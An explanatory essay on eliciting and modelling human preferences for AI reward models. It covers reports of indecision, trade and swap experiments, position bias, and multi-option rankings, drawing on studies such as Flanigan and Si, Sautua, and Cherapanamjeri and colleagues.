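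More data won't help. Flanigan and Si prove that priorities that cancel out like this only make the answers look noisier. At the noise level in their simulations, the person would name Ann 62% of the time, while someone who cared only about family would name her 99% of the time. A learner that isn't given the person's error rate in advance will model the difference as carelessness. The answers are compatible with any weight on equality from 0 to just below 1, so no method of analysing them can recover that weight.

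Other priorities do affect the answers, but in a misleading way. Suppose the person now cares only about proportions and thinks Ann should get 55% of the goods. With two goods, the closest the system can get is one each. Giving Ann the first good improves the outcome by 0.6 on Flanigan and Si's scale if Bob gets the second, while giving Bob the first improves it by 0.4 if Ann gets the second. Someone who averages over the two possibilities will name Ann for both goods, and a Bradley–Terry model can fit these answers perfectly. The model will again recommend giving both goods to Ann, although the person wanted something close to an even split.

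Letting people say "I can't decide" doesn't solve this problem. If the person who cares mostly about equality averages over the possibilities, they have very little reason to favor either side and may honestly report indifference. The learner would then know that the person has no strong view about the first good, but not that they care how the two goods are divided. The learner would find this out by asking about the whole rule, such as whether Ann should get both goods or each person should get one.

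Similar priorities could matter for AI-written replies. Someone might want an assistant to criticise politicians from different parties equally harshly, or to avoid being gentle every time. Comparing two replies to one prompt says little about either wish. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities before interpreting their comparisons. (A later section covers questions about people's reasons.)

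### What hidden indecision costs

In the rest of their simulations, Flanigan and Si use only priorities that can be judged one case at a time. Each decision is a choice among five candidates, each scored from 0 to 1 on five features. There is one priority per feature, so a person's values consist of five weights. Flanigan and Si draw 40 sets of true weights at random, most of them concentrated on a few features.

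They first tested what happens when people have to pick one option. The learner assumed the Bradley–Terry model and used *active learning*, meaning it chose each question to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. It stopped when its estimate settled. Both thresholds were 0.25. The simulated people answered as the learner assumed when they had a preference, but when they were conflicted or indifferent, they chose in one of three other ways.

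| When undecided, the person... | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| goes by the most important feature that is decisive on its own | 1.1% | 17% |
| picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

*Regret* is the value lost by choosing with the learned weights instead of the true ones. Average regret is the average loss, as a share of the typical gap in value between the best and worst candidates. Worst-case regret is the loss on the set of candidates where it is largest, as a share of the largest possible gap.

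The weights themselves were further off. Flanigan and Si measure the error by adding up the absolute differences between the learned and true weights, for a maximum of 2. The three kinds of behaviour produced errors between 14% and 24% of this maximum. For comparison, moving 0.13 of the total weight from one feature to another produces an error of 0.26, or 13%. When people went by their most important feature, the learner overestimated its weight by an average of 0.13. When people chose candidates like themselves, the learner inferred that they valued their own characteristics. When undecided people answered as the learner assumed they would, the error was negligible.

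The low average regret supports the argument that a reward model only has to pick good outputs. Given five random candidates, a reward model with slightly wrong weights usually picks the best one or one that is nearly as good. But training a language model to score highly is more likely than random sampling to find cases where the learned weights give badly wrong scores. The errors also matter if anyone uses the weights to describe what the person cares about.

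These regret figures assume that the weighted sum is the right measure of value even when the person is conflicted. If the person can't compare two candidates, choosing the one with the slightly lower sum counts as a loss, even though they don't prefer the other. Flanigan and Si use the weighted sum for convenience and say that the rule with the highest sum may not be the one the person most prefers.

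### What reports of indecision add

Flanigan and Si then gave several learners 100 questions each. One used reports of conflict and indifference. A second received ideal forced answers, which followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly even when the person would have been undecided. A third discarded the reports, as developers do with pairs that annotators can't judge. The table shows the results for two threshold settings.

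| Learner | Weight error after 100 questions (both thresholds 0.4) | Average regret after 25 questions (both 0.4) | Average regret after 25 questions (both 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the reports | 0.014 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Ideal forced answers | 0.16 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Drops the reports | 0.34 | 1.8% | 5.4% |

With both thresholds at 0.4, the learner that used the reports of indecision brought its error below 0.05, or 2.5% of the maximum, after about 25 questions, which is few enough to ask a real person. The learner with ideal forced answers was still three times as far off after 100 questions.

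Dropping the reports of indecision did worst. It wasted questions and left a non-random sample of answers, drawn only from cases where the person had a preference. A learner that treats those answers as ordinary Bradley–Terry data may never find the true weights, however many questions it asks. At thresholds of 0.6, the learner that dropped the reports had an error of 0.62 after 100 questions, compared with 0.012 for the one that used them.

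The reports beat ideal forced answers, which is more surprising. Flanigan and Si argue that this happens because a report of indecision puts tight limits on the weights. If someone with a conflict threshold of 0.4 reports conflict between A and B, their weight on candour is probably between 0.3 and 0.7. If they instead choose A in a forced comparison, that weight is probably above 0.5 but could be anything up to 1.

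The simulation also gives the reports a less realistic advantage. The simulated people make random errors when a comparison is close, but they never misreport indifference. Suppose that only two features matter, and the learner wants to know whether the weight on the first is above 0.5. It can ask about two candidates who differ by 0.8 on the first feature and not at all on the second. The total evidence is 0.8 times the weight, so with τ_r = 0.4 the person always reports indifference if the weight is below 0.5 and never does if it is above. This answer is reliable even if the weight is 0.52. If the learner instead forced a choice between one candidate who is 0.8 better on the first feature and another who is 0.8 better on the second, a person with a weight of 0.52 would pick the first candidate only 58% of the time. Error-free reports probably account for a good part of the gain, and real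 people's reports would contain errors.

The thresholds also make the simulated people very indecisive. With τ_r at 0.4, they would be indifferent about roughly two-thirds of randomly generated pairs and conflicted about some of the others. Real people flipped the coin in 30% of their answers in the first kidney study and said "I don't know" about only 3% of pairs of gambles. Flanigan and Si found that reports of indecision also sped up learning at lower thresholds, but the advantage in average regret was smaller when the simulated people were undecided less often.

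A learner that received a single answer, "undecided", did about as well as one that received separate answers for conflict and indifference. This is probably because the learner had every candidate's features, so it could usually infer conflict when two candidates differed a lot in opposite directions and indifference when they hardly differed. A reward model has no such list of features for a pair of written replies. Even if the distinction doesn't help a learner estimate weights, it affects what the learner should do with a particular pair.

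The gain also remained when the learner had to estimate the thresholds along with the weights, and when it didn't know the form of the random errors. In both cases it learned almost as quickly. The one exception was at the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about nearly everything and ideal forced answers did better. Flanigan and Si consider that comparison unrealistic because it assumes that people who are almost always undecided still give perfectly well-behaved answers when forced to choose.

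### Honest reports and easy ways out

Flanigan and Si name two more limits. The learner selected its own questions to get a mixture of decisive and undecided answers. Most preference data for language models come from questions that weren't selected this way, so reports of indecision might be rarer or less informative. The simulated people also reported their indecision honestly, whereas real people might report indecision to avoid the effort of deciding.

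Clicking "I can't decide" to avoid effort could do more damage than skipping the question. Suppose someone's weight on candour is 0.75 and their conflict threshold is 0.4, so they prefer A to B. If they report indecision to save time, the learner will take this as evidence that their weight is between 0.3 and 0.7, which moves its estimate away from the truth. Skipping the question would have left the estimate unchanged. If they click "I can't decide" on every hard question, the learner will also overestimate how wide their range of acceptable weights is.

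The kidney studies give some evidence about how often people do this. In the first study, the share of people who flipped the coin ranged from 11% to 56% across the questions with reliable counts. People who only wanted to finish the survey would have flipped it about equally often on every question. But this variation doesn't rule out people who read each question and gave up when it looked difficult.

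The second kidney study included three or four attention checks per person, in which one of the patients had already died. McElfresh and colleagues excluded 18 of the 150 people who were allowed to flip a coin because they gave the kidney to the dead patient. But someone who flipped the coin every time would have passed. A better check would count indecision as a failure when one option is clearly better. When people compare AI-written replies, a developer could include a few pairs in which one reply is a greatly improved version of the other. Anyone who often says "I can't decide" about these pairs is probably not reading them.

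Developers could also discourage people from reporting indecision too readily by asking for a short reason each time. But if giving a reason takes longer than choosing a reply, people who really can't rank the replies will start guessing, as they would if they were forced to choose. Reporting indecision should therefore take about as much effort as choosing a reply.

### Graded answers

Instead of adding an "I can't decide" answer, a developer could let people say how much better one option is, so that a person with mixed feelings could answer "slightly better". Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove that under certain assumptions, graded answers give a less accurate ranking than the same answers with the grades removed, even though graded answers seem more informative.

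In Xu and colleagues' model, every item has a true score, and a larger difference in scores makes people more likely to favour the better item. The person grades how much better their favourite is, from 1 to K. A simple counting method adds up the grades for and against each item. The researchers compare this with counting each answer as 1, whatever its grade.

Suppose x is better than y, and people favour x 60% of the time. Whichever item they favour, their grade is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. If answers for x count as positive and answers for y as negative, a single answer has the following average and variance.

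| Method | Average | Variance | Average ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without grades | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.204 |
| With grades | 0.5 | 7.25 | 0.186 |

The grades raise the average but raise the spread more. After 101 comparisons, the method without grades fails to put x ahead about 2% of the time, and the method with grades about 3%. Xu and colleagues prove that as comparisons accumulate, the chance of an error without grades becomes negligible compared with the chance with them. The same holds for rankings of many items. In their simulations with 40 items, removing the grades gave better rankings at every sample size they tried. With two items, removing the grades helped only once there were enough comparisons.

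The result depends heavily on the assumption that, once people have picked a favourite, the grade they give doesn't depend on how far apart the items are. "Much better" is then as likely for two nearly identical replies as for an excellent reply and a terrible one, so the grades contain no information about the ranking, and adding them up can only add noise. If people say "much better" more often when the difference is larger, as most of us presumably do, the proof doesn't apply. The proof also concerns simple counting, whereas a method that fitted the full model would learn to ignore uninformative grades.

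The model doesn't cover gaps in preference either. It assumes one complete ranking of all the items and allows neither ties nor "I can't decide". The result therefore doesn't count against letting people report indecision. In Flanigan and Si's model, those reports depend directly on the person's weights and on how the options differ.

Even informative grades would be a poor way to find gaps. The person in the candour example would probably say A+ is "slightly better" than A, which is a firm preference for a small improvement. If they had to grade A+ against B, they might also say "slightly better", because they can't justify anything stronger. The two answers look the same in the data, but in the second case the person is giving up a lot of kindness for a lot of candour and has no preference.

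## What can an offer to swap reveal?

"Swap" can refer to three ways of asking about preferences. In an *exchange*, people receive one option and may trade it for another. In an *even swap*, they say how much of one value would make up for losing some of another. In an *order swap*, they compare the same two options again with their positions reversed.

### Trading one reply for another

Suppose a developer gives half of a group the blunt reply A, scored (8, 3), and offers to swap it for the gentle reply B, scored (3, 8). The other half get B and can swap it for A. The developer then repeats both offers with the improved replies, B+ and A+. The table shows what different people should do.

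| Person | Has A, offered B | Has B, offered A | Has A, offered B+ | Has B, offered A+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers B (weight on candour of 0.4) | trades | keeps | trades | keeps |
| Indifferent (weight of 0.5) | either | either | trades | trades |
| Has a gap (any weight from 0.3 to 0.7), with inertia | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Has a complete preference, but dislikes losses | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |

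The third row combines incomplete preferences with Bewley's assumption that people stay with what they have unless they prefer the alternative. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler (2004) uses the same idea to explain why people hold on to things. The fourth row is the usual explanation of the *endowment effect*, the tendency to value something more after receiving it. The explanation is that people judge a trade by its gains and losses, and give a loss more weight than an equal gain (*loss aversion*).

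These two explanations can be impossible to tell apart from trades alone. Say a trade gains G points on one quality and loses L points on the other. At the least favourable acceptable weight, the gain counts for 0.3 and the loss for 0.7, so the person with a gap accepts only if

0.3 × G > 0.7 × L, or G > (7/3) × L

Someone who weighs the two qualities equally but counts every lost point as 7/3 points follows the same rule, so the two people would accept and refuse the same trades between replies. For any other range of weights, there is also a loss-averse person, with a suitable weight and penalty for losses, who would make the same trades.

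The difference matters for value learning because the explanations imply different things to learn. Mandler points out that if people's preferences change with what they hold, we are treating one person with two different endowments as two people, and can't judge whether a trade made that person better off. If the preferences are incomplete, they can stay the same as the person's holdings change.

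### Telling a gap from an attachment

The simplest extra condition is to ask the same people to choose with no starting option. The loss-averse person in the table then picks A+ over B, and B+ over A. The person with a gap might pick B over A+, and A over B+. No complete ranking allows both of those choices, because it would have to put B above A+, A+ above A, A above B+, and B+ above B. If the person draws a new weight between 0.3 and 0.7 for each question, they will make both choices about 14% of the time (0.375 × 0.375). People could also make both choices by mistake, so the developer would need to repeat the questions.

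Without a starting option, people have nothing to trade. To keep the trade, the developer could start everyone with a third reply that scores (3, 3) and let them swap it for A+ or B. Neither swap involves a loss, and attachment to the third reply doesn't favour either one. The loss-averse person therefore takes A+, while the person with a gap might take either.

Researchers can also improve A gradually to measure how much better it must be before people choose it. Someone who has B and accepts weights from 0.3 to 0.7 will trade it for A once both of A's scores have risen by more than two points. The matching loss-averse person needs the same improvement before trading, but with no starting option they would choose A after the slightest improvement. If people need about the same improvement to choose A consistently whether or not they start with B, a gap is the better explanation.

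The developer should also offer A+ to people who have A. Anyone who refuses that trade either doesn't like trading or isn't paying attention. A reader commenting on the philosopher Kevin Dorst's essay *Is the endowment effect due to incomparability* suggests another check, which is to make the trade happen unless the person objects. If people then end up with the new item, they were avoiding action and weren't attached to the old one.

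### What people do when offered a trade

The economist Jack Knetsch published the best-known exchange experiment in 1989. According to Coglode's *Ownership Bias*, he divided 218 people into three groups. One group received a mug and could swap it for a chocolate bar, another received the chocolate and could swap it for the mug, and the third chose between the two.

If everyone has a strict preference and the starting items are assigned at random, half of them should trade, whichever item is more popular. If 80% prefer mugs, for example, 20% of those given mugs will trade and 80% of those given the other item will, which averages 50%. Dorst puts the actual rate in experiments of this kind at around 10%. In a field experiment by Kübler and co-authors (2022), members of a German household panel received a towel or a notebook as thanks for an interview, and 32% traded.

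Transaction costs don't seem to explain the reluctance to trade. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect* (1990), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran markets for mugs and for tokens with a fixed cash value. The tokens changed hands as often as theory predicted, but the mugs changed hands less often. None of these results distinguishes a gap in preferences from indifference, though, because someone who is indifferent between a mug and a pen has no reason to trade.

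Sautua (2016), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Diversification*, dealt with this by paying people to trade. In one condition, 51 people each picked five numbers and one of two ten-sided dice, and would win $10 if their die landed on one of their numbers. Sautua then offered them ten cents to switch to the other die. In the other condition, 49 people each picked a colour and one of two bags, and were offered ten cents to switch bags. Each bag held ten red and blue balls in an unknown mixture.

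Bewley's theory predicts that everyone will switch dice, because each die has the same 50% chance of winning and switching adds ten cents. Yet 47% refused. With the bags, where the chances were unknown, 61% refused. In an earlier experiment that assigned the die or bag at random, 31% refused to switch dice and 49% refused to switch bags. Gaps in people's beliefs could therefore explain the extra 14 to 18 percentage points for bags, but not the refusals to switch dice. Sautua (2017), in *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?*, attributes those to regret, as people imagine switching and then losing when their first die would have won, and concludes that regret and indecision matter about equally.

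Even the extra refusals are uncertain evidence of gaps. The difference of 14 points was only marginally significant (p = 0.078, one-sided). An assistant drew the number of red balls from a cup holding every number from 0 to 10, so people who worked through both draws would have put their chance at 50% here too. Of the 30 people who refused to switch bags, 20 then traded their $10 bet for two $5 bets, one on each bag, whereas Bewley's theory predicts that they would have kept the original bet.

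*The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* (Maltz and Romagnoli, 2015) included the condition with no starting option. In it, 143 students chose between a gamble that paid $10 or $4 and each of 15 alternatives. Later they received that gamble and chose whether to trade it for each of the same alternatives. The table shows how much more often they chose the gamble once they owned it.

| Odds of the starting gamble | Odds of the alternatives | Increase | Loss aversion predicts | Bewley's theory predicts |
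|---|---|---|---|---|
| known | known | 4 points (not significant) | an increase | no increase |
| known | unknown | 12 points | an increase | an increase |
| unknown | known | 10 points | an increase | an increase |
| unknown | unknown | 1 point (not significant) | an increase | an increase |

Loss aversion gets two of the four results right and Bewley's theory gets three. Maltz and Romagnoli suggest that the dissimilarity of the two options matters, not whether the odds are unknown. This fits the candour example, in which only unlike replies are hard to rank. The evidence is modest, however. Each condition had only 31 to 43 students, and a significant result in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ.

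The first row may be compatible with Sautua's finding of many refusals when both gambles had known odds, though the two results seem to conflict. Maltz and Romagnoli's alternatives improved in steps worth 50 cents on average, and a 4-point increase is worth about 15 cents by their conversion method. A reluctance worth about 15 cents would be enough to make people turn down Sautua's ten cents but too small for Maltz and Romagnoli to detect.

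Dissimilarity can't be the full explanation either. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015), about half of the participants repeatedly let chance choose between a lottery and a bet with unknown odds. Hardly anyone did so when a sure payment replaced the bet. A sure payment and a lottery are also dissimilar, but people could apparently rank them.

### Loss aversion, procedure or incomplete preference?

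Economists disagree about what a refusal to trade shows. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, attribute the results to the experimental procedures and conclude that they are not evidence of loss aversion. For example, the results change if the experimenter describes the mug as a gift. People may keep a gift out of politeness, or because they take it as a hint that the mug is the better item.

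Loss aversion also predicts that people who won't trade their mugs will tend to turn down a bet with equal chances of winning and losing the same amount. This prediction mostly fails. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in *Caution and Reference Effects*, report that Chapman and others looked for this relationship in four large representative samples and found none. Kübler's experiment found none either. Two earlier studies had found a mild relationship in more specific samples, and *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes* defends the link, arguing that some people are *gain-loving* and may be especially keen to trade. An average over both kinds of people would understate how much gains and losses matter to each.

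In another version of loss aversion, people feel a loss when they don't get what they expected, even if they never held it. Heffetz and List tested this in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?* by changing only how likely people were to end up with a mug or a pen. Changing expectations alone reproduced none of the endowment effect.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues offer an explanation that is close to incomplete preferences. In their model, a person considers several utility functions and values each option by the most pessimistic:

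V(p) = the lowest value of c(p, v) over every v in the set

where c(p, v) is the sum of money that is exactly as good as p according to the utility function v. Suppose someone thinks a mug is worth either $1 or $2. When they buy, the worst case is that it is worth $1, so they pay at most $1. When they sell, the worst case is that they are giving up $2, so they want at least $2. The gap between the two prices appears even though gains and losses count equally.

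This person's preferences are complete, because caution settles every comparison. That is the main difference from Bewley's theory, in which the comparison remains unsettled and the person keeps what they have. *Completing incomplete preferences* (Qiu, 2015) also derives the gap between buying and selling prices from the way people complete their preferences.

The pattern across goods favours uncertainty about trade-offs, in either form, over loss aversion. A review of 45 studies, cited by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, found that the gap between buying and selling prices was largest for public goods and others that people don't normally buy, smaller for ordinary goods, and smallest for forms of money. The gap also shrinks when people learn that the market price is somewhere in the middle of the usual range. Loss aversion could explain these findings only with the added assumption that losing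 unfamiliar things hurts more.

Dorst thinks people are right to refuse trades between options they can't compare, because a series of such trades could leave them worse off. As one reader objected, the trades could just as easily leave them better off. Still, Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, argues that a series of trades can distinguish indifference from incompleteness, which one-off choices never can. The trades can lead to a worse outcome if the person can't compare the options, but not if the person is indifferent between them. Mandler (2025), in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, restates the test by saying that a person is indifferent between two options only if they rank the same things above both and the same things below both. A and B fail this test because the person ranks A+ above A but not above B.

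### Learning from trades

None of these experiments trained a reward model on people's trades, and there is no well-known example of anyone doing so. Using a standard reward model would cause a problem. Suppose the person with a gap refuses to trade A for B+ or B for A+, but agrees to trade A for A+ and B for B+. If the developer records the reply the person ends up with as the winner, each of the four replies wins once and loses once. The Bradley–Terry model then gives all four the same score, so it assigns no value to the improvements.

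A single scale can't explain these choices, even with a fixed bonus for whichever reply the person already has. If someone who has A accepts A+ but refuses B+, A+ must be higher than B+ on that scale. But when the same person has B, they accept B+ and refuse A+, so B+ must also be higher than A+.

A learner that stores a range of weights can use this data. If the person trades, the new reply is better at every acceptable weight. If they refuse, there is at least one acceptable weight at which it isn't better, which is much weaker information. Improving the offered reply step by step makes the refusals more useful. For a person who has B, an improvement of k points to both of A's scores is just enough when

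k = 5 − 10 × (the lowest acceptable weight on candour)

so a person who starts trading at two points has a lowest weight of 0.3. The same procedure for a person who has A gives the highest weight. But Sautua's results are a warning here. If half of people turn down a slightly better version of what they already have, ranges that come from refusals will be too wide. The developer could measure this reluctance separately by offering A+ for A, then allow for it.

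It is also unclear whether people would become attached to a chatbot's draft. If they don't, an offer to swap may work much like an ordinary comparison, except that people with a gap in their preferences could still keep the first draft by default.

### Even swaps

In the 1990s, the decision theorists John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa popularised even swaps as a way to make hard choices. The person choosing imagines changing how well an option does on one value, then says what change on another value would exactly make up for it. They repeat this until the options are equal on every value but one, or until one option is at least as good as the other on all of them.

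One swap is enough to rank A and B without asking the person to compare them directly. Suppose A's candour fell from 8 to 3, the same as B's, and the person is asked how many extra points of kindness would make up for it. Someone with a weight of 0.4 on candour loses 5 × 0.4 = 2 units of value and gains 0.6 for every point of kindness, so they need about 3.3 points. A is therefore as good as an imaginary reply with scores of (3, 6.3), and B is better because its scores are (3, 8).

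They did have to know the rate at which they would exchange candour for kindness, which is exactly what incommensurable values lack. In general, the number of points needed is

5 × w / (1 − w)

where w is the weight on candour. For someone who accepts any weight from 0.3 to 0.7, every answer from 2.1 to 11.7 is acceptable. An answer below 5 makes B the winner and an answer above 5 makes A the winner. If the developer insists on one number, the result is another forced choice, though it looks like a calculation.

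The developer could instead ask for the largest rise in kindness that would definitely be too little and the smallest that would definitely be enough. From answers of 2.1 and 11.7, the developer can recover the weights 0.3 and 0.7, and can also make some comparisons without an exact rate. Suppose reply D has scores of (3, 4). Lowering A's candour to 3 at even the lowest acceptable rate gives (3, 5.1), which is kinder than D and just as candid. So A is better than D, although the person can't say by how much.

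A refusal to name any number is harder to interpret. The person may have no idea of the rate, or they may think no amount of kindness could make up for evasiveness, which is a firm preference rather than a gap in their preferences. The scale may also be too short. Someone with an exact weight of 0.6 would need 7.5 extra points, which would put A's kindness at 10.5 out of 10, so they might reasonably answer that nothing would be enough. Asking about a smaller loss of candour, such as one point, avoids this last problem.

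An even swap is also a matching question, so we should expect it to give less weight to whichever value seems most important than a direct choice would. Cailloux and Destercke describe a study of a polluted beach in which 48% of people chose a full clean-up over a cheaper partial one, but only 12% of matching answers favoured the full clean-up.

The direction of the swap may matter as well. If the person with a gap names only amounts they are sure about, they will ask for 11.7 points of kindness to give up five points of candour, but will give up only 2.1 points of kindness to gain five points of candour. The two amounts differ in the same way as the two prices for the mug. A developer who asked in only one direction would mistake the answer for an exact rate. Asking in both directions gives the developer the whole range without having to mention uncertainty.

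### Swapping the order

When two replies appear side by side, people may favour one position. To detect this, a developer can show the same pair in both orders. A common way to model it is to add a constant, b, to the score of the reply on the left:

P(the person chooses A when A is on the left) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b)

P(the person chooses A when A is on the right) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − b)

Suppose people choose A 70% of the time when it is on the left and 40% when it is on the right. Solving the two equations gives A a lead of 0.22 and the left side an advantage of 0.63. Without the position effect, people would choose A about 55% of the time. If the two replies were equally good, people would choose the left one about 65% of the time. If the developer had always put A on the left, the reward model would have learned a lead of 0.85, almost four times the correct value.

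Randomising the sides prevents most of this damage, but anyone who looks only at the overall win rate will then miss the effect. Randomising also doesn't remove the effect from individual answers, and most annotators see each pair only once.

There is some evidence that position has a limited influence on human judges, although the studies weren't designed to isolate it. In the kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, the patients' positions varied between repeats, and people gave different answers to the same divisive question about a fifth of the time. Someone who always picked the patient on the left would give different answers half the time. Such people could therefore account for at most about 40% of the answers to these questions, and probably far fewer, since other things also make people change their answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*,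 annotators changed their similarity ratings only slightly when they saw the outputs in reverse order after a long delay. Even this small change may have had nothing to do with order, given the delay. To separate the effects of order and repetition, a developer could repeat half of the pairs in the same order and half in reverse, and compare how often people change their answers.

A person who picks A when it is on the left and B when B is on the left is choosing by position. This flip can have several causes, so it doesn't show that they had no preference.

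| Person | A or B? | A+ or B? | A+ or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, picks the left one when tied | flips | A+ both times | A+ both times |
| Has a gap, picks the left one when unable to compare | flips | flips | A+ both times |
| Has a complete ranking, but misses small differences | flips | may flip | A+ both times, if the difference is noticeable |
| Clicks on the left without reading | flips | flips | flips |

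As with the small-improvement argument, the second and third rows can look the same unless the developer improves B as well. Noise can also produce a flip. Someone who chooses A 60% of the time, whatever its position, will choose differently in the two orders 48% of the time. About half of those flips will favour the left side and half the right, whereas a real position effect favours one side.

Inertia could explain why a gap would produce a position effect. Mu (2019), in *Amendment Voting with Incomplete Preferences*, analyses someone who goes through a list one option at a time and keeps the current one whenever they can't compare it with the next. If people read the left reply first and treat it as the current one, those with a gap will choose whichever reply is on the left, just as they would keep the one they had in an exchange. But someone with a gap who follows the rule "when in doubt,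 be gentle" will choose B in both orders and never flip.

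## What do three or more options reveal that two do not?

The questions so far have asked people to compare two options. A developer could instead show someone several replies at once and ask them to pick the best, rank them, or select every reply for which no other reply is better. The answers can reveal patterns that pairwise comparisons hide, and selecting several replies can reveal a gap in someone's preferences. But larger menus take longer to read, and an extra option can change how people choose between the others.

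### Picking the best of three

Suppose the person in the candour example sees replies A (8, 3) and B (3, 8) and a middling reply, M (5.5, 5.5). M is worth 5.5 at every weight. A is worth more when the weight on candour is above 0.5, and B when it is below 0.5. Someone who draws a new weight between 0.3 and 0.7 for each question will therefore choose each reply half the time in all three pairs, and so will someone who just guesses. Their answers differ only when they see all three replies together.

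| Person | Any pair | Picks A from three | Picks B from three | Picks M from three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a new weight each time | 50–50 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The person with changing weights never picks M because either A or B beats it at every weight except 0.5. The pairwise answers don't show that A's value rises whenever B's falls.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for the *correlated probit* model, a random utility model in which the utilities of all the options come from one joint normal distribution. The distribution has an average utility for each option and a covariance for each pair, which measures how much the two utilities vary together. With three or more options, infinitely many of these distributions produce the same pairwise choice rates. For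 example, if all the averages are equal, people choose each option in a pair half the time, whatever the covariances are.

Counting the unknowns helps to explain this. Choices depend only on differences in utility, and doubling every difference does not change the choices. With three options, that leaves four unknowns, but the three pairs provide only three choice rates. With n options, there are n − 2 more unknowns than pairs.

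Best-of-three answers provide the missing information. When y beats z, either y is the best of the three or x is above them both, so

P(x ≻ y ≻ z) = P(y beats z) − P(y is the best of x, y and z)

The chance of the ranking A ≻ M ≻ B is 50% − 0% = 50% for the person with changing weights and 50% − 33% = 17% for the person who guesses.

The rest of the proof is geometric. Because only differences matter, each draw of three utilities is a point in a plane. Three lines, one for each possible tie, divide the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking. The draws form an oval cloud, and a pairwise choice rate is the share of the cloud on one side of a line. If we stretch the plane until the cloud is round, the pairwise rates give the distance from each line to the cloud's centre, and the share of draws in a wedge gives the angle between two lines. These angles show how much stretching the plane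 needed, which determines the covariances. With more than three options, the pairs that different triples share put all the triples on the same scale.

The number of answers needed grows roughly as n²/ε², where n is the number of options and ε is the largest acceptable error in any average or covariance. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, because every pair has to appear in about 1/ε² questions. For ten options and an error of 0.1, this comes to 10,000 answers, before constant factors. Their guarantee also includes a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is a lower limit on the chance of each ranking of any three options. Three options have six possible rankings, so γ is at most one-sixth and the factor is at least 4.7 billion billion. The method needs far less data in practice, but it still suits large groups of people better than one person.

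In the experiments, a model used a person's ranking of four options to predict which of two other options that person would prefer. The table gives the median accuracy. The logit model extends Bradley–Terry to larger menus and has no correlations between options.

| Data | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal averages, no correlations | 50% | 50% | 50% |
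| Simulated, equal averages, random correlations | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Simulated, equal averages, extreme correlations | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Sushi (the set that everyone ranked in full) | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix films with at least 150,000 ratings | 61% | 56% | 61% |

(The Netflix row is for the version that identifies each film individually and uses no description of it.)

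The gains are large when only correlations can predict the answer. On real data, the best-of-three model never beat the logit model by more than two percentage points, because some films and dishes are more popular than others. The probit model trained on pairs often did worse than the logit model, and in the simulations it had learned correlations that didn't exist.

Correlations matter more for deciding which options to offer together. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the logit model recommended fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. The best-of-three model recommended sea urchin and ordinary tuna, because opinions of sea urchin are divided and it tends to appeal to people who like tuna less. Similarly, an assistant could offer someone a blunt draft and a gentle one. Two blunt drafts might have higher average scores, but the mixed pair is more likely to include the draft the person wants that day.

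### The same pairs, different favourites

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues) gives an example with six language models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. The other population has ten equally large groups with more varied rankings. In both, the alphabetically earlier model wins every pairwise comparison by 60% to 40%, so a Bradley–Terry leaderboard would be the same for both, even though the populations differ in which models users rank first.

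| Population | Favourite model | Picks from a menu of a, c and f |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposed groups | a 60%, f 40% | a 60%, f 40% |
| Ten varied groups | a 50%, b 30%, c 20% | a 50%, c 40%, f 10% |

If users try only the top three models, everyone in the varied population finds their favourite, while 40% of the divided population see only the three they like least. One person whose priorities change could produce either pattern, by wanting the opposite of what they usually want on 40% of days or by having ten milder moods.

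A three-option menu reveals the difference because the person judges all the options in the same state of mind. Several pairwise questions could do this too, as long as the person's view doesn't change while they answer. If their weight on candour changes from one question to the next, only replies shown together are judged with the same weight. Haghtalab and colleagues keep pairwise questions, but ask each user several of them and assume that users answer consistently. To choose a fair top k, the number of comparisons they need from each user grows roughly in proportion to k.

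### Ranking the replies

A ranking of three replies contains the same information as a best-of-three choice and the pairwise choices combined, as MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people’s preferences* notes. The standard model for rankings is *Plackett–Luce*, in which people pick the best reply, set it aside, pick the best of the rest, and so on. If r(y) is the score of reply y and S is the menu, then

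P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_k) = ∏ exp(r(y_i)) / Σ exp(r(y))

The product runs over the k positions in the ranking, and each sum covers the replies in S that the person hasn't yet placed. With two replies, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Only the scores enter the formula, so Plackett–Luce still assumes that everything a person cares about fits on one scale. The person with changing weights shows what can go wrong. They rank the replies A ≻ M ≻ B half the time and B ≻ M ≻ A the other half. Fitting the same kind of model to their pairwise answers, their picks and their full rankings gives three different results:

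| Data from the same person | Score of M compared with A and B |
|---|---|
| Pairs | equal |
| Best of three | lower, without limit |
| Full rankings of three | 0.35 higher |

The model fitted to rankings predicts that M will come first 41% of the time, but M never comes first. M scores high because it never comes last. A developer who switches from pairs to rankings but keeps a single score for each reply can therefore get a worse description of the person's favourites.

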